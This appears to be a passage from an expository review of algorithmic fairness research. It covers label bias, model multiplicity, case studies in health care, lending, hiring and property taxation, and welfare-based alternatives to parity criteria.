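Equal opportunity prevents this outcome. Rejecting everyone in group B would give that group a true positive rate of zero, so the algorithm would have to reject everyone in group A too. That would produce 120 errors on the records, compared with 100 for the best rule, so the algorithm chooses the best rule. This rule satisfies the constraint because it approves two thirds of the recorded positives in each group. Accuracy on the records falls from 70 to 67 percent, while true accuracy rises from 58 to 67 percent.

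This works because the accurate data on group A outweigh the biased data on group B. Rejecting the 90 people in group A whom the best rule approves adds 30 errors to the records, while rejecting their counterparts in group B removes only 10. Blum and Stangl's condition for missing positives expresses the same comparison:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0

With the numbers above, the condition holds as long as group B makes up less than three quarters of the population. More generally, if group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, equal opportunity recovers the best rule no matter how severe the two biases are, provided some of group B's positives remain in the data with the correct label.

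Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data and allow a separate rule for each group. If the same rule were best for both groups, the decision-maker could avoid the biased data by learning that rule from group A alone.

### Why the choice of criterion matters

Equal opportunity can correct for these biases because they affect group B's positives at random. The positives that remain are still typical of the group's positives, so a classifier's true positive rate measured on the biased data is correct.

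Other criteria depend on quantities that the bias distorts. Suppose no one is missing from the data, but a third of group B's positives are labeled negative. Among the 90 people in group B whom the best rule approves, the data show 40 positives and 50 negatives, and among the 90 it rejects, 20 and 70. The best rule still has a true positive rate of two thirds in both groups. But its false positive rate appears to be 42 percent in group B and 33 percent in group A, because the mislabeled people it approves count as mistaken approvals. Equalized odds therefore rules out the best rule. When positives are missing instead of mislabeled, the false positive rates are correct and equalized odds works as well as equal opportunity.

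Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. With two thirds of group B's positives missing, the best rule approves 50 of the 120 people who remain in group B, or 42 percent, compared with half of group A. That rule violates demographic parity, so the algorithm has to choose another. Blum and Stangl concluded that demographic parity was inadequate in all their models, but Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derived conditions under which it also recovers the best rule. If mislabeling is the only bias, those conditions are the same as for equal opportunity. Nobody is missing in that case, so the best rule still approves half of each group.

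A decision-maker could also correct the data directly, by giving group B's positives more weight until their share of the group matches the share in group A. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting can correct either bias on its own but can fail when negatives are also missing. Suppose that 60 of 240 people in group B merit approval and that the best rule identifies them perfectly. Two thirds of the 180 negatives are missing from the data, and half of the 60 positives are mislabeled as negative. The data then contain 30 people labeled positive and 90 labeled negative, a base rate of 25 percent, which matches the true rate. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, even though half of the people who merit approval have a negative label. Equal opportunity still recovers the best rule in this example.

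Sharma and Deshpande proved that Blum and Stangl's conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extended the result to cases where some people are harder to classify than others, and to rules that can leave uncertain cases undecided. All the biases in their analysis preserve the ranking of people within each group. A hiring manager who undervalues some members of a group, such as mothers returning to work, more than others could change that ranking, and then a different threshold for the group would not be enough to correct the error.

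Bias can also accumulate when one model's decisions become the next model's training data. Suppose the two groups are the same size, η is 1/3, and a fifth of the remaining positive labels in group B turn negative in each round. After three rounds, 51 percent of group B's original positive labels remain, and the equal opportunity constraint still recovers the best rule. After four rounds, only 41 percent remain, and the constraint leads the algorithm to reject everyone in both groups.

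### Simulations in which the truth is known

Researchers can compare proxy accuracy with true accuracy only if they know the true outcomes, so most tests of this position use simulated data. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) treated the rearrest records in the COMPAS data as the truth and sampled them so that both groups had the same base rate. They changed some of the labels to disadvantage one group and trained several classifiers on the altered data, including some designed for demographic parity. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary one when measured against the altered labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the original labels. This advantage grew as the researchers altered more labels.

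Wick and colleagues acknowledge that this result can seem circular, since they made the true labels equal across groups. They answer that a fair classifier need not be accurate, because one that decides at random is also fair. The simulation shows that practical methods can improve true accuracy under these assumptions, but it does not show how often real data meet them.

In a second experiment, the researchers also removed some of the disadvantaged group's positive examples from the training data. Two of the fair classifiers then overcorrected and favored that group when applied to the whole population. The training data made the group look less qualified than it was, so learning to approve equal shares of each group meant holding it to a lower standard. A third classifier, which enforced parity on a representative, unlabeled sample, kept approval rates nearly equal.

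Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, simulated a university that wants to admit students with high potential but can observe only their grades. Potential is distributed equally across two groups, but discrimination affects the grades. Their fair method had lower utility than an unconstrained model when they calculated utility from grades, but about the same utility when they calculated it from potential. The fair method also had a much smaller gap in admission rates between the groups. Both methods fell short of the best possible policy.

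Rateike and colleagues also used real data on criminal defendants, credit applicants and medical patients, for which only proxy utility was available. Adding a fairness constraint to an otherwise identical model lowered proxy utility from 4.6 to 3.6 for defendants, from 20.4 to 19.4 for credit applicants and from 7.6 to 6.8 for patients. Their own method scored 6.2, 20.3 and 8.0, roughly equal to or better than the unconstrained model, and had smaller gaps between groups. But it also learned from data on rejected applicants, which the other models didn't use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fairness.

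### When the labels are right but the features are less informative

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) place the bias in the features instead of the labels. In their example, a school uses an exam to find qualified applicants, who make up half of each group. Qualified applicants in both groups score 4 on average. Unqualified applicants average 0 in the advantaged group but 1 in the disadvantaged group. The standard deviation is 1 for qualified and unqualified applicants in both groups. The exam therefore separates qualified from unqualified applicants less well in the disadvantaged group.

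The most accurate cutoff is 2 for the advantaged group, with errors on 2.3 percent of applicants, and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, with errors on 6.7 percent. One way to achieve equal opportunity is to lower the disadvantaged group's cutoff to 2. The school then rejects only 2.3 percent of qualified applicants in each group, but it accepts 16 percent of unqualified applicants in the disadvantaged group, and its error rate for that group rises to 9.1 percent.

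Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always an ideal distribution of features for which the fair rule is also the most accurate. Here, the cutoff of 2 would be best if unqualified applicants in the disadvantaged group scored 0 on average, as they do in the other group. They recommend measuring accuracy on this kind of ideal data.

The theorem gives little reason to think that fairness can be achieved without losing accuracy in practice. Dutta and colleagues note that the ideal distribution is not unique. The cutoff of 2 would also be the most accurate if unqualified applicants in the disadvantaged group still scored 1 and qualified ones scored only 3. Describing a population that suits a rule does not show that the actual applicants resemble it, and the school has to choose among those applicants.

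Another of their theorems, more useful to a decision-maker, shows that collecting an additional feature makes it easier to separate the qualified from the unqualified whenever the feature carries information about merit that the existing features lack. If the school added a second, independent test on which qualified applicants in the disadvantaged group averaged 2 and unqualified ones averaged 1, its lowest possible error rate for that group would fall from 6.7 to 5.7 percent. The school would have to pay for the test, but it would then lose less accuracy by requiring equal opportunity.

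### Health costs as a stand-in for health

The best-known case of a biased proxy label comes from American health care. Health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for programs that give them extra attention from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm that predicted the cost of each patient's care instead of how ill the patient would be.

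The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm's cost predictions were close to calibrated. At the median risk score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. But at the score that led to automatic selection for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this difference to barriers such as transportation and work schedules, and to Black patients' experiences with doctors, including discrimination and a lack of trust. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but accurate predictions of cost still understated Black patients' needs.

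The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, each with a different label, and simulated using each one to fill the program's places. The program enrolled 1.3 percent of the sample.

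| Patients selected | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The second algorithm was a third worse than the first when measured only by costs, but about 60 percent better when measured by illness. The gain came from a better label, without any fairness constraint. This is strong evidence that a bad label can make a fairer rule look wasteful, but it does not show that a parity criterion would have found the right patients. Black patients make up 29.2 percent of the selection in the second row but 12 percent of the sample, so demographic parity would have ruled out that selection.

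The right label also depends on whose utility counts. An insurer that wants to reduce spending may have good reason to predict costs. Obermeyer and colleagues consider the manufacturer's choice of label reasonable for that purpose, but point out that these programs mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall. They suggest the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays as another label.

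Doctors made the final decisions about most patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores.

The choice of inputs can also matter, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this question for the same kind of program. For example, past spending helps predict future spending, but using it as an input favors patients who had easier access to care over equally sick patients who had less.

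### The same data can support opposite conclusions

These arguments depend heavily on the assumption of equal base rates. In the example with missing positives, the data on group B contained 30 positives and 90 negatives. If instead no one is missing, and only 30 of the 120 people in group B merit approval, the algorithm receives the same 300 records and, under equal opportunity, produces the same rule. The constraint now does harm, because the 100 errors on the records are real errors and the unconstrained rule would have made only 90.

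Wick and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulations. When they left the difference between the groups' base rates in the COMPAS data, fair classifiers were at first less accurate than the ordinary one, even when measured against the original labels. The fair classifiers became more accurate only after the researchers had altered enough labels.

Statistical analysis of the records usually cannot determine which situation a decision-maker is in. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, explain that many causal models can produce the same dataset, so choosing among them requires experiments, expert knowledge or further assumptions. But the data can sometimes rule out a particular explanation. Favier and Calders, in *How to be Fair?*, describe conditions that observed data must satisfy if a given type of bias has corrupted an originally fair distribution.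 For instance, if group B has a higher recorded base rate than group A, mislabeling group B's positives as negatives cannot explain the difference. Satisfying these conditions does not show that the bias occurred.

Equal base rates are more plausible for some outcomes than for others. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption by citing offenses that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The Broward County estimates concern violent crime, where records are probably less biased, so bias is less likely to account for them.

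The argument also depends on which outcome is supposed to be equal. Two groups may have the same potential at birth but different chances of repaying a loan today because of unequal schooling or discrimination by employers. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a person with a disability who has trouble repaying because employers won't hire them. A lender that records the default correctly has no labeling error to fix, and it still loses money. There may still be good reasons to approve the loan, but they have to rest on justice or welfare.

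### What evidence could settle the question

Decision-makers can test for some of these biases, but a test that reveals one kind may miss another. Auditors can use paired profiles to look for discrimination in the judgments that become labels. For example, they could send doctors two descriptions of a patient that are identical except for names associated with different ethnicities, then compare the treatments the doctors recommend. Kusner and Loftus caution that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

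The problem of *selective labels*, in which a decision-maker sees outcomes only for the people it approves, requires a different method. A lender that overestimates how likely a group is to repay will make bad loans and discover its mistake, but a lender that underestimates it will refuse good applicants and never find out that they would have repaid.

The lender can learn about people it would normally refuse by approving some of them at random. It then gives each of these borrowers extra weight to represent the similar people it refused. If it approves one in 20, for example, each borrower counts as 20 people. Rateike and colleagues note that such large weights can make the estimates unstable, which is one reason their method also uses information about rejected applicants. They also call for a wider discussion of whether making random decisions about people is ethical.

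Random approvals can be expensive. In the lending example, the 80 applicants with a score of 0.7 would repay 77.5 percent of the time on average if 30 of them were misjudged. A lender with many such applicants would need to make about 150 random loans to distinguish that rate from 70 percent by two standard errors. If the original scores were correct, it would lose 75 on these loans on average. If the scores were too low, it would lose about 19 and learn that it had been refusing good borrowers in this group.

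Approving applicants at random reveals outcomes that would otherwise be missing, but it doesn't correct outcomes that people record unfairly. A university that admits students at random will still misjudge their potential if its teachers grade one group more harshly. It would need another measure of achievement, such as exams marked without names. Researchers can similarly check arrests against victims' reports of crime, and health spending against laboratory results. Obermeyer and colleagues used laboratory results and found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same risk score.

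## The case that the cost is small because many models perform alike

Even with accurate records, a fairness requirement can reduce utility very little, because decision-makers rarely use the best possible model. They often have several almost equally accurate models to choose from, a situation called model multiplicity, and may be able to pick one that treats groups more equally.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, count two models as equivalent if their performance on the same test data differs by less than some small margin, ε. Many equivalent models exist because an error rate fixes the number of mistakes but not who suffers them. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 60 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. Three models might make these decisions:

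| | Good applicants refused (A, B) | Bad applicants approved (A, B) | Approved in A | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5, 15 | 15, 5 | 70 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 13, 7 | 8, 12 | 55 | 55 |

Each model makes 40 errors, so all three are 80 percent accurate. If the lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it earns 10 with each model. Yet the gap in approval rates is 30 percentage points under Model 1 and zero under Model 3. A lender that looks only at accuracy or profit has no reason to prefer any of the three and could end up choosing Model 1.

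### Why a cost at the optimum is compatible with multiplicity

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a parity constraint generally lowers the utility of the best threshold rule. Their theorem is compatible with multiplicity because it concerns the best rule that the available information allows. A real model learns from limited data and usually falls short of that rule, so it may be possible to change some of its decisions without losing utility.

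Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated where a trade-off becomes unavoidable. They define a firm's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the weight on false positives. Let group 1 have the higher base rate, BR₁. A rule with equal selection rates and at least the same utility exists if and only if the firm's current utility is no higher than

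U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome. In the lending example, a perfect model would approve the 60 good applicants in group A and the 50 in group B, and earn 110. The cheapest way to equalize approvals is then to refuse ten good applicants in group A, which leaves a profit of 100. Any model that earns 100 or less, including the three above, which earn 10, therefore has an alternative that earns at least as much and has no gap.

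This threshold is of little help in judging what a lender can achieve in practice, because it allows for every possible way of dividing applicants into approved and refused, including divisions that nobody could find from their features. Laufer and his co-authors accept this limit and use the result only to rebut firms that might claim that a fairer alternative is mathematically impossible.

If a lender can find a fairer model that earns the same profit as its current one, it might also find a less fair model that earns more. Compared with that model, the fairer one still has a cost. Multiplicity therefore supports the claim that a lender can become fairer without earning less than it does now, which is weaker than the claim that fairness is free.

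### Four public programs with limited places

The best-known evidence that fairness requires little loss of accuracy in practice comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programs that can help only a limited number of people, schools or buildings. Three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth was a hypothetical program based on public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom supplies.

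| Program | Outcome predicted | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Richer and poorer neighborhoods |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | Student does not return next year | 10,000 | 25% | Students who are old for their grade and others |
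| Help with fundraising, DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded in four months | 1,000 | 24% | Schools with more and less poverty |

The researchers measured each program's utility by its precision, the share of places that go to cases where the predicted outcome occurs. They measured fairness by the ratio between the groups' true positive rates, so their criterion was equal opportunity. The ratio would be 2 if, among residents who would otherwise go to jail, the Kansas program reached 20 percent of those who are white and 10 percent of those who are Black.

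To bring the ratio to 1, they gave each group its own threshold. They first trained many models on past data and used each one to rank the members of a later cohort within their groups. Because they knew that cohort's outcomes, they could set the number of places for each group by working down the lists together, keeping the true positive rates equal, until the places ran out. They then retrained the model and applied the same allocation to a still later cohort, which they used only to measure the results.

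Before the adjustment, all four programs had large disparities. In Kansas the true positive rate was about 50 percent higher for white residents than for nonwhite residents, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250 percent. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities and changed precision by at most one percentage point in any program, which is five of the 500 places in Kansas or 100 of the 10,000 in El Salvador. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but with only five to ten test cohorts per program, the tests could have missed a small loss. The one-point limit is therefore more informative than the lack of significance.

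In a separate test of many models on one Kansas cohort, the adjustment lowered precision by an average of 0.06 percentage points. Across several cohorts, the models the researchers would have chosen without considering fairness had true positive rates 40 to 100 percent higher for white residents than for Black residents. After the adjustment, the rates were nearly equal. The results for Hispanic residents, who made up about 11 percent of each cohort, were less stable.

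The models' precision was about twice that of random selection in three of the programs and more than four times that of random selection in Kansas, so the trade-off was not small merely because the models were useless.

The study is better evidence that disparities can be reduced with little loss of performance than that multiplicity makes this possible. In the Kansas test, every unadjusted model had a significant disparity, so choosing the fairest of the accurate models would not have been enough. The researchers needed separate thresholds for different groups, which American courts may treat as discrimination when the groups are racial. The researchers also tried combining the models that worked best for each group, but the combined model was no more precise and was less reliable for small groups.

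### Why the Broward County estimate was higher

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that released defendants would commit 4 to 9 percent more violent crime under parity constraints. This loss looks larger than the losses Rodolfa and colleagues found partly because the two studies use different units. Out of 1,000 defendants, the court in Broward County detains 300 and releases 700. Suppose that 70 of those released would commit a violent crime. A 9 percent increase is then about six more crimes, which lowers precision among the 300 detainees by about two percentage points. That is still more than the loss in any of the four programs, but the difference is much smaller than it appears from the percentages.

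The two studies also used different fairness criteria, since the Broward County analysis did not include equal opportunity. Goethals and colleagues found the largest average losses of precision under demographic parity, not equal opportunity.

The selection rates also differed. The court detained 30 percent of defendants, whereas the program in El Salvador had places for about 3 percent of students and San Jose could inspect about 11 percent of its properties. Rodolfa and his co-authors suggest that fairness adjustments reduce precision less when lists are short. People who need help are common on both sides of a high cutoff, so a small change in the thresholds can equalize the true positive rates. The evidence is mixed. In Kansas, the adjustment had almost no effect on precision at any list length they tried, and Goethals and colleagues often found the largest drops in precision on short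 lists.

The starting models probably matter more. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared each constrained rule with the best rule for their own risk scores, so every swap moved away from an optimum. Rodolfa and colleagues tested their models on later cohorts, after people's circumstances and public policies had changed. By then, a model's ranking of people near the cutoff is partly noise, so replacing one of them with another loses little utility. If this explanation is right, fairness reduced utility only slightly partly because the predictions were imprecise, and moderately better predictions could make the loss larger.

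Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where the data are much less informative about one group than about another.

### When better information improves both

American counties tax homes in proportion to an official estimate of their value. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, compared these assessments with the prices of 26 million homes sold between 2018 and 2023, in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. They counted an assessment as accurate if it was close to the sale price, and a county's assessments as unfair if they were *regressive*, meaning that they overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. If a county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, the owner of the cheaper home pays a third more tax per dollar of value. By one measure, 98 percent of counties had regressive assessments.

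The main cause is that assessors lack information. Buyers tour a home and read inspection reports, while most assessors know only a few basic facts about it. Assessors' estimates therefore drift toward the local average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, and better information corrects both errors.

The researchers tested this in two ways. They first built two models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three features of each property and the other using those three and up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of these. Next, they added Census data about neighborhoods to existing assessments in 1,619 counties, leaving out states that cap annual increases in assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229, and the other nine had a trade-off.

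The additional Census data also lowered average assessments in neighborhoods where more than about 30 percent of residents are Black, although the researchers had no data on the race of individual owners.

Accuracy and fairness do not always improve together, even in property taxation. Owners of expensive homes are more likely to appeal their assessments. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct errors, but they can make the system more regressive because overvalued cheap homes stay overvalued.

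Two features of this case limit what it implies for lending or detention. First, a perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair by this standard, whereas a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when base rates differ between groups. Second, many counties had much room to improve. In a 2019 survey, only 16 percent of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models. Smith and colleagues caution that trade-offs may be more common where agencies already use the best available methods.

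### Benchmarks where the cost grows with strictness

Studies that train a model to be fair on standard datasets usually find that it loses some accuracy. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, trained a small neural network on four datasets and gradually increased the weight on fairness. With no weight on fairness, the network was about 85 percent accurate at predicting high incomes, 87 percent at predicting heavy use of medical care and 80 percent at predicting creditworthiness. On the income and medical data, accuracy stayed fairly stable at low weights, rising slightly at first on the medical data, and fell more noticeably at higher weights. The results on the credit data, which cover only 1,000 people, were erratic, but accuracy tended to fall there too.

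Their fourth dataset was COMPAS, where they measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' average predicted probabilities. Raising this ratio from at most 0.64 to 0.95 lowered accuracy from 96.6 to 96.1 percent. When they applied the same measure only to people who reoffended, raising it from about 0.7 to 0.96 lowered accuracy to 93.0 percent. These figures may be unreliable, because COMPAS itself classified only about 65 percent of the defendants in ProPublica's data correctly. An accuracy of 96.6 percent suggests that the network's inputs somehow revealed the outcome.

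Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, proved that parity reduces accuracy more when it changes decisions farther from the threshold. If a person has the outcome with probability η, switching from the more accurate decision to the less accurate one lowers the expected accuracy of that decision by |2η − 1|. The reduction is 0.1 for someone with a probability of 55 percent and 0.8 for someone with a probability of 90 percent.

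Their experiments also show that the measured accuracy loss depends on the method. They summarized each method's trade-off curve by the area it covers, where a larger area means a better combination of accuracy and demographic parity. On photographs of celebrities, the area was 0.82 for their own method and 0.61 for the weakest of the others. On the income data, the areas were 0.80 and 0.65. A better algorithm may therefore avoid some of the accuracy loss that a study attributes to fairness.

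### The legal search for a less discriminatory alternative

Multiplicity has a practical use in American law. Under the *disparate impact* doctrine, a lender, employer or landlord can be liable for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. Once a plaintiff shows this effect, the defendant can argue that the practice is necessary for a legitimate business purpose. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a *less discriminatory alternative* that serves the same purpose.

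Black and colleagues argue that companies should have to search for equally accurate models with smaller disparities before they use a model. Plaintiffs rarely have the data or expertise to do this, while developers already compare many models to find the most accurate one. They could compare approval rates at the same time for little extra money. On this view, a company cannot call its model necessary if a reasonable search would have found a less discriminatory alternative. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) adds that developers who can choose among such models may owe a clear justification for their choice.

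The proposal avoids one legal problem that separate thresholds raise, because a developer who compares the overall effects of several models does not use race to decide about any individual. Black and colleagues therefore think the proposal is compatible with the Supreme Court's decision against affirmative action in college admissions. In the Kansas program, however, choosing among models was not enough.

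This argument depends heavily on what counts as equal performance. Some American courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective," while some regulators have accepted a comparable one. The lending company Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white applicants. The monitor then tried different combinations of input features and model settings. Because Upstart's measure of performance was uncertain, the monitor treated any model within the range of uncertainty as equivalent, and found several with smaller disparities. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the proposed alternative would make its model unacceptably less accurate.

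A difference too small to measure reliably can still be real, and it could cost a large lender a lot of money. But if a lender is allowed to reject every alternative that might be slightly worse, it will almost never have to change its model. Black and colleagues point out that regulators have sometimes expected companies to give up revenue. In cases against the car lenders Honda and Toyota, for example, the federal consumer finance regulator proposed alternatives that would have reduced their interest income.

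A 2025 executive order from President Trump also called disparate impact liability into question, and the order's effect on employment law was still unclear in May 2026.

### Fairness gains that vanish on new data

A search can also find improvements that are not real. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points in approval rates, and a lender tests each one on a separate sample of 500 applicants per group. If approval rates are near 50 percent, the best-looking model will appear to have a gap of only about 2 points by chance. If the lender adopts that model, the expected gap among future applicants will still be 10 points.

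Laufer and colleagues give a more extreme example, a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the lender's old data and everyone in its new data. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless for future applicants. They conclude that courts cannot identify a less discriminatory alternative from measured performance alone. Courts also have to judge whether the model is likely to work on future applicants, for instance by considering how complex it is.

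To see how much a simple search could achieve, they retrained models on random resamples of the data or with different random starting points. From each set of 100 models, they chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one part of the data, then tested it on another. The table compares the chosen model with the average model in its set on the task of predicting high incomes.

| Model and search | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility (points) |
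|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Random forest, new starting points | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| Random forest, resampling | −1.0 | +1.2 |

The random forests, which combine many decision trees, became both fairer and more useful, but the gap shrank by at most one point. The gap shrank most for the decision tree, with no clear loss of utility. On a much smaller set of German credit data, where the gap was already small, no search reduced it significantly.

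The model with the smallest gap in the first test often no longer had the smallest gap in the second. On the income data, it still did in 30 to 73 percent of searches, depending on the method. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing a firm for rejecting a model that later turned out to be fairer. They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, but that a firm with full information could efficiently find one that comes very close.

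### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent study of algorithmic hiring, shows how fairness can fail in use even when a vendor tries to build it in. The study analyzed about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. A model for each position compared their play with that of current employees, then either recommended the applicant or did not. Pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model.

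American regulators screen for discrimination in hiring with the four-fifths rule. They look for a group whose selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's, and the difference must also be statistically significant. With all positions pooled, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The Black rate was 90 percent of the white rate, well above the threshold. Earlier research by pymetrics had also found no violation in pooled data.

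Pooling positions can hide large differences. If 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants are recommended for one position, and the reverse for another of the same size, both positions violate the rule but the combined rates are equal. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested positions separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 17.6 percent had an adverse impact before correcting for the large number of tests, and 10.6 percent did after. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 5.3 percent of 883 positions.

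These positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of those from Asian applicants. If the screening had recommended every group at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed. The true numbers may be higher, because most applicants did not report their race.

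When employers rely on a single vendor, applicants also benefit less from the existence of many different models, because someone rejected by one employer's model is less likely to do well with another's. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

The study shows that a small gap in pooled data is not enough to support a claim that fairness requires little loss of predictive performance. To support that claim, the vendor would have to show that the gap is small for each position, among the people who apply, and then measure how much predictive performance it gave up to achieve this. New York City's guidance on audits of hiring algorithms does not require that level of detail, and its example calculation appears to combine data from different positions and employers. The study does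 not show that fairness would have required a large loss for these employers. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well applicants would have performed, and they could not tell whether less discriminatory models were available at a similar cost.

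## The case for judging decisions by welfare instead of parity

A parity criterion compares how often groups receive a decision but does not measure how the decision affects them. If pymetrics had recommended every group of applicants at the same rate for every position, the employers would have passed the four-fifths test, but the rates alone would not show whether the applicants were better off. A recommendation may matter a great deal to someone who is out of work and very little to someone with three other offers.

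In the lending example, too, demographic parity holds whether the lender approves 50 people in each group, 20 in each group, or nobody at all. Advocates of a welfare standard would instead estimate what each outcome is worth to the decision subject and compare decision rules by the resulting utilities. A *social welfare function* combines everyone's utilities into a single number. The simplest one adds them up, while others give extra weight to people who are badly off.

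### Stricter constraints that help nobody

One way to test parity against welfare is to tighten a fairness constraint step by step and see who gains. Hu and Chen (2019) did this in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* for a support vector machine, an algorithm that separates people into two classes with a straight boundary and the widest possible margin. They defined a group's welfare as the share of its members who receive the favorable classification.

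Exact parity criteria are hard to optimize, so Hu and Chen used a common approximation:

−ε ≤ (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) dᵢ ≤ ε

Here zᵢ is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, z̄ is the average of z, and dᵢ measures how far person i is from the boundary, with positive values on the favorable side. The constraint limits how much the average dᵢ can differ between the two groups, and a smaller ε makes it stricter.

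A small enough reduction in ε makes the constraint stricter and raises the algorithm's training loss, but the boundary moves too little to pass anyone, so everyone receives the same decision as before. Larger reductions move the boundary past one person after another. Sometimes a person loses a favorable classification and nobody else gains one. Whether that person merited approval or was approved by mistake, one group is worse off and the other is no better off. Hu and Chen show that tightening the constraint can even make both groups worse off.

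A decision-maker who always prefers the stricter constraint therefore violates the *Pareto principle*, which holds that society should not choose an option if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

Hu and Chen demonstrated this on the Adult dataset of American incomes. They traced the welfare of women and men as ε rose from zero to about 0.175, where the constraint stopped affecting the solution. Neither group's welfare rose or fell steadily, and at several points a looser constraint was better for both groups than a stricter one. Such reversals therefore occur outside specially constructed examples, though a single dataset cannot show how common they are.

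Two features of the model limit the conclusions it supports. First, Hu and Chen measure the decision-maker's utility by training loss, which is not the same as profit or accuracy. If the boundary moves without changing anyone's decision, the number of errors stays the same, and if an unqualified person loses an approval, the decision-maker makes one fewer error. Second, the constraint limits average distances from the boundary, so making it stricter need not bring the groups' approval rates closer together. Hu and Chen note that their welfare findings also apply to many other methods with approximate fairness constraints. The findings are therefore a serious reason for caution about such methods, but weaker evidence against exact parity.

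### Two different rules for choosing

Parity and welfare can also conflict when a designer applies both exactly. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, compare two designers. One maximizes accuracy subject to a parity criterion. The other chooses from behind a *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment developed by the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, in which people design a society without knowing who they will be in it. The second designer maximizes

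Σ p_g φ(U_g)

where p_g is group g's share of the population and U_g is the average utility of its members. The function φ always increases, but it may rise more slowly at higher levels of utility, which makes gains to a badly off group count for more. If φ is the square root, for example, the designer prefers utilities of 2 and 2 for two equally large groups to utilities of 1 and 3, although the totals are the same.

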